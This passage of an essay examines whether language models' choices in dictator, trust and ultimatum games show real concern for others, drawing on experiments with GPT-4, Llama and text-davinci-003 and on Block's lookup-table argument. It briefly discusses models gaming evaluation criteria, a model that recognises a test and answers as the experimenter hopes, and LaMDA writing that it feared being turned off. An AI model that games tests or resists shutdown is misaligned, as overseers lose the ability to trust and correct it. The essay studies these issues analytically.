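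Investors sent about $6.00 out of $10 in the trust game and $3.60 when trustees could not return anything, so 60% of the amount sent did not depend on a possible return. Trustees returned about $5 in the trust game and $2 when no investor had trusted them. More than half of what looked like a trustee's generosity was therefore a response to how the investor had treated her. The design does not separate the effects of expected return and willingness to take risks on the investor's extra $2.40.

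In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the two investor games on language models. They gave each model 53 personas with a name, age, job and background, and asked it to write out beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 when nothing could come back. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, and a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, did not send more when a return was possible.

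GPT-4 thus sent about 91% as much when no return was possible as when one was, compared with 60% for people. If we treat GPT-4 as we would a person, this is evidence of greater altruism, but we would also expect it from a model whose answers depend little on whether the trustee can return money. The size of the gift is more informative, because inequality aversion can't explain GPT-4's average in this game. After sending $6.30, GPT-4 has $3.70 left and the recipient gets $18.90, whereas a player who dislikes inequality would send at most $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50. Concern for the total payoff could explain the average, and so could a habit of sending half or a bit more. The answers also came from personas, so they show how GPT-4 portrays 53 different people rather than what it does without a character to play.

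Xie, Chen and colleagues did not run Cox's game for the trustee, which would separate a wish to benefit the investor from a wish to return a favour.

### Trusting a person and taking an equal risk

To isolate what they call prosocial preference, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared how often models trusted a person with how often they took an equally risky gamble. In one version, the model chose between a fixed payment and trusting another player, who had a 46% chance of repaying the trust. In the other, it chose between a fixed payment and a gamble with the same chance of paying off. GPT-4's personas trusted the person 72% of the time but took the gamble only 21% of the time. In a 2012 study by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, the figures for people were 54% and 29%. Most of the other models leaned the same way, but Vicuna 13B did not.

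This comparison rules out a simple taste for risk. A player who considered only the odds and her own payoff would choose the same way in both versions, but GPT-4 was less willing than people to gamble and more willing to trust. The gap between the two choices was 51 percentage points for GPT-4 and 25 for people.

However, the gap doesn't show that GPT-4's choices were for the other player's benefit. When a person replaces the gamble, trusting her leaves her better off whether or not she repays the money, so someone who wants her to have money has a reason to trust her. But refusing also implies that she is dishonest. Fetchenhauer and Dunning thought this explained much of the human result, and used the term "principled trustfulness" for the feeling that one ought to treat a stranger as trustworthy. A language model's choices might also reflect the texts that each prompt resembles, since many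 texts about trusting somebody present trust as a good thing and many about gambling advise against it.

The risky dictator game, which Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2004, is an intermediate game that would help separate the motives. If the model declines the risk, it and a second person each get $10. If it accepts, a random draw decides the payoffs. Both players get $15 with probability p, and otherwise the model gets $8 and the other player gets $22. Nobody can feel distrusted because the other player makes no decision, but the other player still gains if the model accepts.

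Suppose an experimenter ran the trust game, the risky dictator game and the solitary gamble with the same payoffs and probability. If GPT-4 took the risk in the risky dictator game about as often as it trusted a person, concern for the other player's payoff would be a good explanation. If it took the risk only about as often as it gambled alone, the explanation would have to be something about trust. Xie, Chen and colleagues ran the risky dictator game and found that GPT-4 accepted more often as the odds improved, but they compared that game with a trust game that had the same payoffs, not with the solitary gamble.

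### Changing what a gift is worth

The multiplier is the easiest thing to vary in a dictator game, and it separates motives that all produce an even split. Suppose the dictator has 100 and gives x, which the experimenter multiplies by m. She keeps 100 − x and the recipient gets m·x. The two payoffs are equal when

x = 100/(1 + m)

This is 20 when m is 4, 50 when m is 1, and 80 when m is 0.25. As long as she is ahead, each dollar she gives narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, where β is the cost of each dollar by which she is ahead, giving is worthwhile only if β·(1 + m) is more than 1, in other words if

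β > 1/(1 + m)

The threshold is 0.2 at m = 4, 0.5 at m = 1 and 0.8 at m = 0.25. She gives until the payoffs are equal if her β is above the threshold, and gives nothing if it is below. The table shows the predicted gifts for several players.

| Player | m = 4 | m = 1 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives half by rule | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inequality averse, β = 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Inequality averse, β = 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
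| Inequality averse, β = 0.331 (human average) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximises the total payoff | 100 | any amount | 0 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is the ordinary dictator game, where the players in the first three rows all give 50. Their choices in the other columns distinguish them. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* reports that in Andreoni and Miller's experiments with humans, 6.2% of dictators gave only when it cost them less than a dollar to give the other player a dollar, as someone who maximises the players' total payoff would.

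Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, applied this method to two OpenAI models. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half in the ordinary dictator game and described this as fairness. After varying the multiplier, Dodivers and Rafai concluded that the model was choosing half as a focal point, an answer that stands out whatever the payoffs are. ChatGPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than inequality aversion. This is probably the best evidence for the experimentalists' view, because two models that might look equally fair in the ordinary game differed when the experimenters varied the multiplier.

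As the previous section noted, though, a constant gift of half also fits a player who maximises her own payoff multiplied by the recipient's. The experimenter could distinguish her from a player who always gives half of the pot by giving the recipient some money at the start. If the recipient starts with 40 and m is 1, the player who maximises the product gives 30, while the other still gives 50. For ChatGPT-3.5, the focal point is the simpler explanation, but varying the multiplier alone doesn't establish it.

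Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used multipliers of exactly 4 and 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They mainly wanted to change the model's internal activity, but they also recorded its ordinary choices as a baseline. They publish these baselines as smoothed curves without stating the average gift at either multiplier, so nobody can check the predictions in the table against exact figures. An average alone would not be enough, because a model that gave 0 half the time and 100 the other half would have the same average as one that always gave 50. The most useful figures would be the probabilities that the model assigns to 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 at each multiplier.

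Zhang and colleagues report that, without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 46.4% in the ordinary dictator game but sent only 16.4% as the investor in a trust game. People give 28% as dictators and send about half as investors. The model's drop is in the direction that inequality aversion predicts, whereas a rule of giving half predicts no drop. An investor who wants equal payoffs sends 25% if she expects nothing back from the tripled gift, and about 36% if she expects the trustee to return a fifth of the tripled amount.

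The two prompts are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. The model must "divide" $100 in the dictator game and choose how much to "send" in the trust game. In the trust game, the money is also tripled and the model is told that the other player may return some. "Divide" may suggest halves more strongly than "send", so some of the apparent fairness in the dictator game may come from the verb. Cox's approach would be to change these things one at a time.

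The multiplier test also requires some arithmetic. A model trying to equalise the payoffs might fail to work out that it must give 80 when m = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to output only a whole number, which left it no room to write out the calculation. A researcher could list both players' payoffs for every option, or first check whether the model can calculate them. Wang and colleagues included a worked example and comprehension questions in their budget tasks, as experimenters often do with people.

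### Which controls researchers have run on language models

To separate motives in the trust game, researchers have varied the multiplier, removed the investor's chance of a return, and compared a risky choice about a person with a lottery. They have also compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game, which differs only in giving the recipient a veto. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) works out a case with 40 cents to divide. A selfish proposer who thinks the responder has an α of 0.5 (the cost to the responder of each cent by which she is behind) offers 10 cents in the ultimatum game, just enough for the responder to accept, but gives nothing as a dictator. A proposer with a β above 0.5 (the cost to the proposer of each cent by which she is ahead) offers half in both games.

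Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten leading models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game, so at least part of those five models' ultimatum offers was probably strategic. The results for the other five are harder to interpret, because neither a fair-minded player nor a model that ignores the veto has a reason to offer more when the recipient gains one. Studies that use only the ultimatum game can't separate fairness from strategy in this way. For example, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of bargaining and other choices, estimates β from average ultimatum offers.

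Some studies have run partial versions of the computer-partner control. In the trust game, Xie, Chen and colleagues found that most of their models sent more when the prompt described the trustee as a human rather than a language model. Vicuna 33B sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less to a model. *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, a working paper on the ultimatum game, reports that models' choices vary with the stakes and with whether the opponent is a human or an AI. But the human experiments used computers because nobody benefits from a computer's earnings, and that is not obviously true of an AI opponent in a story about dividing money. A closer equivalent would be to tell the model that the experimenter will delete the recipient's share. If the model still gave half, the gift could hardly be for the recipient's benefit.

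Capraro and colleagues tested the taking option by giving GPT-4 the instructions from human experiments and asking it to predict how 1,000 people would choose, rather than to choose for itself. It predicted that 77.4% would give something in the ordinary dictator game and 55.5% would when they could also take. It also predicted that the taking option would reduce even splits from 23.6% to 8.5%. Human choices change in the same directions, although GPT-4 overestimated how much people give in both games.

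No one seems to have published versions of the other designs for language models: the button that reveals the recipient's payoff, the black box, Batson's escape, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic lights, or Cox's game for the trustee. Some would need changes. An assistant trained to gather relevant information might click the button every time, whatever it would then do with the answer. Batson's design works because watching Elaine is unpleasant, so an experimenter would have to find something that a model avoids and offer it an escape from that.

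Passing a well-known control is weaker evidence of a motive in a language model than in a person. A person who gives less when she can also take has usually not read List's paper, but a model may have, and GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of the result. A model that gives less when it can take may therefore be reproducing a pattern in human behaviour that it learned from text. Unfamiliar combinations of payoffs reduce this problem. Suppose the dictator has 100, the recipient starts with 37, and whatever the dictator gives is multiplied by 2.3. A strongly inequality-averse dictator should give about 19, one who maximises the product of the two payoffs should give about 42, and one who maximises the total should give everything. A model is unlikely to have seen these answers, so it would have to work them out from the payoffs.

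Critics can still object, as Batson found, that there is always another rival explanation. Experimentalists reply that this is true of any scientific claim, and that a motive which keeps predicting choices in new situations deserves more confidence than one nobody has tested. This reply is stronger for people than for language models, because we know much more about what motivates people and can list the plausible rivals. A language model might make the choices an other-regarding preference would produce through some computation that no experimenter has thought of.

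## The view that evidence from inside the model is needed

Suppose two language models both give 50 out of 100 in the ordinary dictator game, 20 when the experimenter multiplies gifts by 4, and 80 when she multiplies them by 0.25. One calculates each player's payoff and chooses the gift that makes the payoffs equal. The other predicts which answer a human reader would approve of, and readers happen to approve of equal payoffs. The two models might make the same choices in every game anyone has run, even though only the first aims at equality.

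Researchers who want evidence from inside the model think that choices alone can't tell us which of these we are dealing with. Their argument has four steps:

1. Different processes can produce the same choices.
2. Developers train language models on human text and then on human approval, so the models would give generous answers with or without any concern for others.
3. When two hypotheses predict a choice equally well, observing that choice is no reason to favour either.
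4. Generous choices therefore can't show that a model has an other-regarding motive, and researchers have to examine the computations behind them.

The argument is about the motive claim only, not the choice claim or the fit claim.

Zhang and colleagues give a practical version of this view. They write that a model may choose generously because it has learned a general pattern of social decision-making or because it responds to cues in one particular setting. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, but a general pattern need not be concern for others. It could be an equal-split norm that the model applies everywhere.

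### Block's lookup table

The best-known example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense, and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each later remark, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. The machine could respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of all its replies in advance.

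This is much easier to do for the dictator game. If we allow 1,000 sizes of pot, 1,000 starting amounts for the recipient and 100 multipliers, there are 100 million possible games. A programmer could fill in a table with the gift that a strongly inequality-averse player would choose in each game, and the file would fit on a phone. The table's choices would all be consistent with one another and would pass every multiplier test, but it would be odd to say that the table dislikes inequality.

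Interpretationists think that having a preference just means behaving in ways that the preference best explains. They could accept that the table has a preference, or they could add a condition that the choices mustn't come from a stored list. Block considers a similar amendment to the definition of intelligence and replies that it gives up the behavioural view, since the amended definition refers to how the machine produces its answers.

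We hardly need Block's lookup table for preferences. He notes that philosophers already had a simpler objection to defining pain or desire by behaviour: different combinations of mental states can produce the same behaviour. Someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem in pain will wince like anyone else. In a dictator game, a player who cares nothing for the recipient but badly wants to seem kind will give like someone who cares. Block needed the table for intelligence because it's hard to see how an unintelligent person could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

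One objection is that the machine could never be built. By Block's rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the example about real systems. No language model could store a list of that size, so it must compute most of its answers, and the practical question is which computation it uses.

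Some philosophers also reject Block's explanation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the processes behind it. If that is correct, the example does not show that internal processes matter.

Block claimed only that at least one kind of process, such as looking up stored replies, cannot count as intelligent. He did not require a system to work as we do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny their intelligence because of that difference. This suggests that researchers studying language models should not expect to find a copy of human empathy. They can instead look for processes that would disqualify a generous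 choice as evidence of other-regarding preferences, such as one that produces "half" in response to "divide" whatever the payoffs are.

### The gaming problem

Block's programmers set out to build a machine that seemed intelligent, but language models learn to sound human as part of their ordinary training. A developer first trains a model to predict human text, which includes stories about sharing, advice on fairness and studies of the dictator game. The developer then trains it to produce answers that people rate highly, and an answer that keeps all the money presumably gets lower ratings than an even split.

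The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss a closely related difficulty in *What has feelings?*, an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel (available in full on York University's news site, YFile, 2023). In 2022, a Google engineer became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because it wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. In a person, such a statement is evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data were full of descriptions of feelings that people find believable, so we would expect it to produce statements like this even if it felt nothing. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and they stress that a system can game our criteria without intending to deceive anyone.

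Actions can have the same problem as words. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London to train doctors, that makes pained faces when someone presses on it. Its expressions are modelled on typical human responses, so they are not evidence that it feels pain.

A generous split is open to the same doubt, although I think "no evidence" would be too strong here.

A preference about payoffs differs from a feeling because it has to affect choices when the payoffs change, in ways an experimenter can work out, while a feeling need not show up in any particular choice. Training also doesn't count against a real motive. A child learns to share partly from what adults say and approve of, and we don't usually conclude that she has no concern for others. Training on human text and approval explains why a model gives generous answers, but it doesn't settle what kind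 of process the training built.

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, raises a similar worry about using models as stand-ins for human participants. Ma distinguishes "external sociological validity", which is whether a model's behaviour corresponds to that of human subjects, from "internal representational validity", which is whether the model encodes something like the recipient's situation in a way that affects its computations. Ma writes that matching human averages is "necessary but insufficient" for validation, since a model could match them by completing familiar patterns of text.

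Neither kind of validity establishes a motive. A model might give 28% on average, as people do, and accurately represent the recipient's payoff, but use that representation to choose a gift that would look respectable.

### What brain scans added to behaviour

The best precedent for using internal evidence to separate motives is a study of people. In 2016, Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and three colleagues published an experiment in *Science* on two motives for giving, empathy and the wish to repay kindness (reciprocity). Each of the 34 participants met two partners who were working with the experimenters. In the empathy group, participants watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money to spare the participant from shocks. The other partner did nothing notable in either group.

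Participants then lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose between more money for themselves and more for a partner. They chose the generous option more often with the partner who had suffered or helped than with the neutral one. The increase was about the same in both groups, so it did not show which motive caused it.

The researchers tested whether a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, could identify each participant's group. For each prediction, they trained it on the other participants' data. Guessing would be right half the time.

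| Information about each participant | Accuracy | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in generous choices | 41% | 0.93 |
| Activity in three brain regions | 55.2% | 0.3 |
| Seven measures of connectivity | 68.4% | 0.016 |
| The three most informative of those measures | 77% | 0.0007 |

The connectivity measures estimate how activity in one region affects activity in another, along with the inputs each region receives from elsewhere. These measures distinguished the motives, but the amount of activity did not. The 77% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the three measures after seeing how much each contributed. An accuracy of 68.4% means about 23 correct predictions out of 34, compared with 17 from guessing.

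The table also makes the comparison with behaviour look more one-sided than it is. When the researchers also told the classifier how often each participant had been generous to the neutral partner, its accuracy from behaviour rose to 64.2%, just short of statistical significance. The equivalent addition to the connectivity data raised its accuracy to 83%.

The two motives looked alike on average but produced different patterns of choice when the researchers divided participants by how generous they had been to the neutral partner. Empathy increased giving only among the less generous half, and reciprocity only among the more generous half. This is the kind of difference experimentalists would hope to find, but each subgroup had only seven to nine people, so the result needs to be replicated.

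The scans alone didn't reveal the motives either. Hein and her colleagues knew which motive to look for in each participant because they had tried to induce it. They had some evidence that this worked, since participants who felt worse while watching the shocks later gave more to the person who had received them. But if watching the shocks had mainly made people feel guilty, the classifier would have learned to detect guilt, which the researchers would have labelled empathy.

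A similar experiment on a language model would face a further difficulty. The experimenter could tell the model in one story that the recipient is in pain, and in another that the recipient once helped it, and then train a classifier to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations. But the story is still in the model's input when it chooses, so the classifier might do well just by detecting words about pain. The experimenter would have to test the classifier on new stories with different wording, and then change the activations to see whether this affects giving in the way the proposed motive predicts.

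### Whether this asks more of models than of people

Economists who think consistent choices are enough to show a preference see a double standard in demanding internal evidence from models but not from people. Comparing models with animals raises the same objection, since we credit some animals with altruism based on their behaviour alone.

The usual answer is that we bring a lot of background knowledge to human behaviour. Other people have brains like ours and share our evolutionary history, so when a stranger helps someone for reasons that would move us, it's reasonable to suspect that similar processes are at work. We share less biology with other animals, but we also have less reason to suspect imitation. Andrews and Birch point out that octopuses and crabs do not use human-generated data to mimic behaviour we find persuasive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons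 You Think*, Birch says that when a mouse behaves as though it were sentient, nobody has to worry that it knows what humans find convincing.

This is a good reason to treat models differently, but shared biology can't be the only thing that matters. Block's Martians have no biology or history in common with us, yet most people would still credit a Martian with other-regarding preferences if it regularly helped others when doing so left it worse off. We would become more doubtful if we learned that it had spent its youth studying human stories about kindness and being rewarded for answers that humans liked, because this education would give us another explanation for its behaviour.

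If so, evidence about how a model was trained could help make its behaviour informative again, without researchers having to look inside it. Suppose a developer removed every discussion of dividing money from the training data, and the model still shared according to the recipient's needs. That would be evidence against the idea that it had copied its answers. The experiment would be hard to run, because ideas about fairness appear in almost every kind of human writing.

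People also imitate generosity and seek approval. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game experiment, participants dividing money were less generous when they could avoid knowing how their choice affected the recipient. We are often too quick to infer altruism from human behaviour, so part of the double standard might be better fixed by requiring stronger evidence before we attribute altruism to people.

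### Where the label "altruism" comes from

Defenders of behavioural tests also object that researchers rely on behaviour to interpret a model's activations. A researcher labels a pattern of activations "altruism" because it appears when the model behaves altruistically and because altering it changes that behaviour. If she doubts that the behaviour is good evidence of altruism, she should also doubt the label.

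Zhang and colleagues looked for the relevant patterns in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it matched prompts that differed in a single word, which assigned it either a generous or a selfish persona, and comparing the activations. This comparison can identify what distinguishes generous from selfish choices in that model, but not whether the model made a generous choice out of concern or to fit the persona, since the prompt asked for a generous character.

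The objection shows that internal evidence depends on behaviour at first, but such evidence may become more informative later. Doctors first check a blood test against patients whose symptoms make the diagnosis clear. They can then use it on patients with ambiguous symptoms, and sometimes trust it over the symptoms. Hein and her colleagues began to do something similar with brain connectivity. When participants gave to a neutral partner, for whom the researchers had induced no motive, their connectivity resembled the pattern for empathy-based giving and differed from the pattern for reciprocity. The neutral and empathy patterns did not differ significantly, but in a sample this small that is only weak evidence that they are the same.

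Researchers have no agreed example of a language model acting out of concern for others, so they can't look inside the model for what is distinctive about such cases. They can do this with humans, because almost everyone agrees that some people sometimes act out of such concern. They could look in the model for a marker found in humans, but a language model has no insula or striatum, and even in humans the evidence doesn't identify a single brain region. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review that includes 32 brain-imaging studies, finds a network spread over many regions, including some involved in valuing outcomes and others in taking another person's perspective.

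Andrews and Birch face a similar problem with sentience. They want markers based on the kinds of computation a system performs, but they think current theories of consciousness, which rest on evidence from humans, don't yet show which features are essential. They propose studying animals in which sentience evolved independently to find what those animals share. Concern for others might need similar work before anyone can recognise it in a very different system.

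### Two versions of the view

Someone who thinks internal evidence matters could hold a strong or a weak thesis. The strong thesis is that no amount of behaviour could justify the claim about motives without internal evidence. The weak thesis is that internal evidence can raise or lower our confidence in that claim, as any other relevant evidence can.

Andrews and Birch come close to the strong thesis for sentience when they write that a marker that can be gamed provides no evidence at all. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on Birch's later work, agrees that tests should include features of a system's architecture but suggests that the gaming problem might be solved in a way that keeps behavioural evidence useful. Birch has also continued to work on behavioural tests and co-authored an experiment on language models. According to Scientific American, it builds on an experiment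 in which researchers shocked hermit crabs at different voltages to find out when they would abandon their shells.

The four-step argument supports the weak thesis better than the strong one. To support the strong thesis, it would have to show that the competing hypotheses predict the same result on every behavioural test, but the simpler competitors predict different results on some tests. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives in order to benefit the recipient and an 80% chance that it repeats familiar answers. The table shows how three results would change her estimate. The probabilities are invented, except that the last row uses the 68.4% accuracy from Hein's study and assumes the test is equally accurate for both hypotheses.

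| Result | Probability if it gives for the recipient's benefit | Probability if it repeats familiar answers | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split in the ordinary game | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Predicted gift in an unfamiliar game | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Positive result on an internal test | 68.4% | 31.6% | 35% |

The even split barely changes her estimate, as the argument implies. The unfamiliar game changes it a lot, more than the internal test does. A result should change her estimate to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than another, whether it comes from behaviour or from inside the model.

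Internal evidence is more valuable when a rival explanation predicts the same choices as concern for the recipient, even in unfamiliar games. For example, the model might choose the gift it predicts a human reader would approve of. A behavioural test could separate the two explanations if the experimenter found a case where readers would approve of something that harms the recipient, and the model had reason to know about the harm. Such cases may be hard to construct, and a model that recognised the test might choose whatever the experimenter hoped to see. If researchers could block the model's prediction of approval without disturbing anything else, they would have a more direct test, because a model that gives for the recipient's sake should keep giving.

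Negative results are easier to interpret than positive ones. If a researcher removed everything the model had computed about the recipient's payoff and its offers stayed the same across many games, the offers could hardly have been for the recipient's benefit. If the offers changed, she would have ruled out a fixed habit of giving half, but the model might still want equality, follow a norm about payoffs or seek approval, since each of these also requires knowing what the recipient gets.

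## The view that a language model has nothing of its own to give up

A person who gives away $5 in a dictator game has $5 less to spend, but a language model that writes "5" loses nothing, because it has no money before or after the game. Sceptics think this makes the choice worthless as evidence of altruism, which biologists and economists usually define as accepting a loss to benefit someone else. They think better games and closer study of the model's computations won't help, because there is no sacrifice to explain.

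### What a free gift can show

A sacrifice matters as evidence because it puts a lower limit on how much the giver cares about the recipient. Let k be how much a player values a dollar she keeps, and w how much she values a dollar the recipient gets. She would give a dollar away only if w is at least k. People can spend what they keep, so k is well above zero, and a gift suggests that w is too. If k is zero, a gift shows only that w isn't negative, so the player might care about the recipient a great deal, slightly or not at all.

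However, an even split is an odd choice for a player with nothing to lose. If k is zero and w is even slightly positive, she should give away all $10. If both are zero, she has no reason to prefer $5 to any other amount. Most of the models tested by Einwiller and colleagues and by Cook and colleagues offered about half, so either they choose as if the dollars were worth keeping or they follow a rule about equal shares. Sceptics can accept either explanation, because a character in a story about dividing money usually wants some of it and often splits it evenly.

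### The player as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed this idea into a general account of chatbots. A developer sets up a chatbot by putting text before the conversation to describe a character, such as a friendly and knowledgeable assistant. The model then continues the text with what that character would plausibly say. Shanahan et al. compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one character in advance.

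Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If she regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it never had a particular one in mind. (A model that writes private notes could record one at the start, as the researchers acknowledge.) Similarly, a model that gives $5 in a dictator game may not have had any attitude to the recipient before it wrote the number. Shanahan and colleagues write that a dialogue agent "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*", and on this view the model wrote what a character in that position might do.

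This is clearest when the researcher chooses the character the model plays. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates moral evolution using agents with different moral types, which decide how much to give their offspring. Selfish parents hoard resources, while some kin-focused parents give up nearly all their health points. Such results show that a model can portray a devoted parent, which does not establish that the model itself is devoted to anyone.

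The role-play account's authors point out two limits. The account describes base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well it applies to models trained further on human feedback, as almost all public chatbots are. They also note that playing a role can have real consequences when an agent can send email or use a bank account. If such an agent gives someone $50, that person has the money whether or not the agent was playing a generous character.

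Their account also suggests a way to detect something more stable than a passing role. They expect a chatbot that is making things up to give very different answers when a user regenerates its reply, and one with false information stored in its weights to give much the same answer each time. By that test, offers that cluster tightly around half seem to come from something fixed in the model, though a fixed tendency to write "half" is still not a sacrifice.

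### Paying a model in tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2023) made the main attempt to give a model a real stake, reported in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*. In December 2022, they ran experiments on four OpenAI models: text-davinci-003, the most capable, and the smaller text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001. Instead of imaginary dollars, they offered tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges for its models. The experimenter promised to buy tokens to use the model's services, with the number depending on the model's answer.

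The researchers first needed to know whether the models would take more tokens when nobody else was affected. If a model doesn't do this, the amount it shares could just be a random number. In one version, the model wrote how many of X tokens to accept, so writing "0" got it none. In the other, it wrote how many to refuse, so writing "0" got it all X. A model that always wrote the largest number in the prompt would do well in the first version and badly in the second. X took every value from 10 to 1,000.

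The model then played dictator games with the same range of stakes. It could share its tokens with one of the other three models, or give their monetary value to the experimenter or to a charity. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept tokens, nobody else affected | Took the maximum in 87% of trials |
| Refuse tokens, nobody else affected | Kept the maximum in 98% of trials |
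| Share with another AI model | Median share of 32% to 36%, depending on the model |
| Share with the experimenter | Median share of 22% |
| Share with a charity | Median share of 24% |

Across both versions of the first task, text-davinci-003 took the maximum in 92% of trials. The other models did so in fewer than one in five of their intelligible answers. In the dictator games, the other models typically shared 1% or less, often exactly one token. This would look like extreme selfishness if the first task hadn't shown that they didn't reliably take the most tokens for themselves. Johnson and Obradovich therefore concentrated on text-davinci-003. Studies that use only the dictator game would benefit from a check like the first task.

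The refusal task is also a useful comparison for the dictator games, although the researchers don't use it this way. In both, the model starts with X tokens and can write a number that reduces them. It gave up tokens in about 2% of trials when nobody would receive them, but shared at least 1% of them in 94% of trials when someone would benefit. We would expect this from a player who values both its own tokens and the recipient's gain. We would also expect it from a model that completes the text sensibly, because the word "share" suggests giving, while refusing something free for no reason is strange.

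It is much less clear that the model lost anything by giving up tokens. When the experimenter buys more tokens, OpenAI receives the money and the model produces more text. The model can't save the tokens or use them for a purpose of its own, and its weights stay the same however many the experimenter buys.

Text-davinci-003 took more tokens when it could, but it might have done the same with anything. A defender of the experiment could reply that economists don't ask why someone values money, and only observe that she takes more when she can. A useful control would offer the model up to 500 pebbles on a distant beach instead of tokens. If it took the maximum just as often, the 92% would show only that models write the larger amount when a prompt offers something, and the tokens would be no more real a stake than the dollars.

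The wording of the claim also became more cautious. Lifeboat Foundation's *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’ altruism displayed by large language models* reports that the study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The published title refers to completions that "simulate altruism". A completion is the text a model adds to a prompt, so the new title describes the model's output without attributing a motive to the model, which seems better. Text-davinci-003 is very old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

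### Giving away a user's money

A language model that handles real money usually handles someone else's. An accountant who gives her client's savings to charity without asking isn't generous, however much good the charity does. The same goes for an assistant that gives away half its user's money, because the user bears the cost.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested what people consider appropriate in this situation. The researchers asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate each of the 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was. Half rated the choices of a human dictator, and the other half rated those of a language model to which the human had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common rating, so their answers show what they thought others would find appropriate.

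The even split got the highest rating in both groups. But on a scale from −1 to 1, people rated eight of the 11 splits 0.10 to 0.21 lower when the model made them, including every split that left the dictator with more. The even split was among the eight, so part of the effect may be a dislike of delegating the decision at all. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made it on someone's behalf. For offers of less than half, whether a model had made the offer made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people think a model should be neither ungenerous nor too generous with the money of the person it acts for.

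These are outsiders' judgements about what is proper, and users might want something different done with their own money. Still, they suggest that an assistant that divides its user's money evenly is doing roughly what people expect. The even split is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant cares about the recipient, since a developer who wanted an acceptable assistant would train it to split money this way. In the study by Cook and colleagues, if Phi 4 and OLMo 2 had cared about Player A as well as the recipient, they would have had some reason to hesitate before advising her to give away half.

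### Preferences that don't require a sacrifice

The argument that a language model has nothing of its own to give up is more convincing against altruism than against other-regarding preferences in general. The definition of an other-regarding preference doesn't require giving anything up. The students in Engelmann and Strobel's experiment gave up nothing, because every allocation paid them the same, but their choices still showed what they valued in other people's payoffs. A judge who divides an estate between two heirs can have views about fairness without contributing any of her own money.

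An experimenter could therefore stop pretending to pay the model and have it divide real money between two strangers. If it gave more to the poorer one across many unfamiliar cases, the fact that it gave up nothing itself wouldn't be evidence against a preference for helping her. The results wouldn't show how strong that preference was, since it might disappear if the model had to give something up to help her. They also wouldn't show whether the model was helping her or following a norm about need.

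Interpretationists can also answer the role-play objection. On their view, it doesn't matter whether a character or the underlying model is the "real" agent. If the same character decides how an agent spends money and how it answers requests for help, then that character's preferences predict what the agent will do. Shanahan and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the difference between acting for oneself and merely role-playing it starts to look moot once role-play affects the world.

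This seems right, but the reply works only if the character stays the same through ordinary changes in the task and the wording. We don't attribute an actor's kindness on stage to her, because she drops it after the performance, and a persona in the prompt can change a model's choices just as easily.

### Agents with something to lose

Many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. An agent can have a score to raise, a limited number of turns or a place in a group, and helping another agent can mean giving up some of these. Experiments with such agents come closer to testing a real sacrifice than a single question about $10 does, but they vary a lot in how much the agent gives up by helping.

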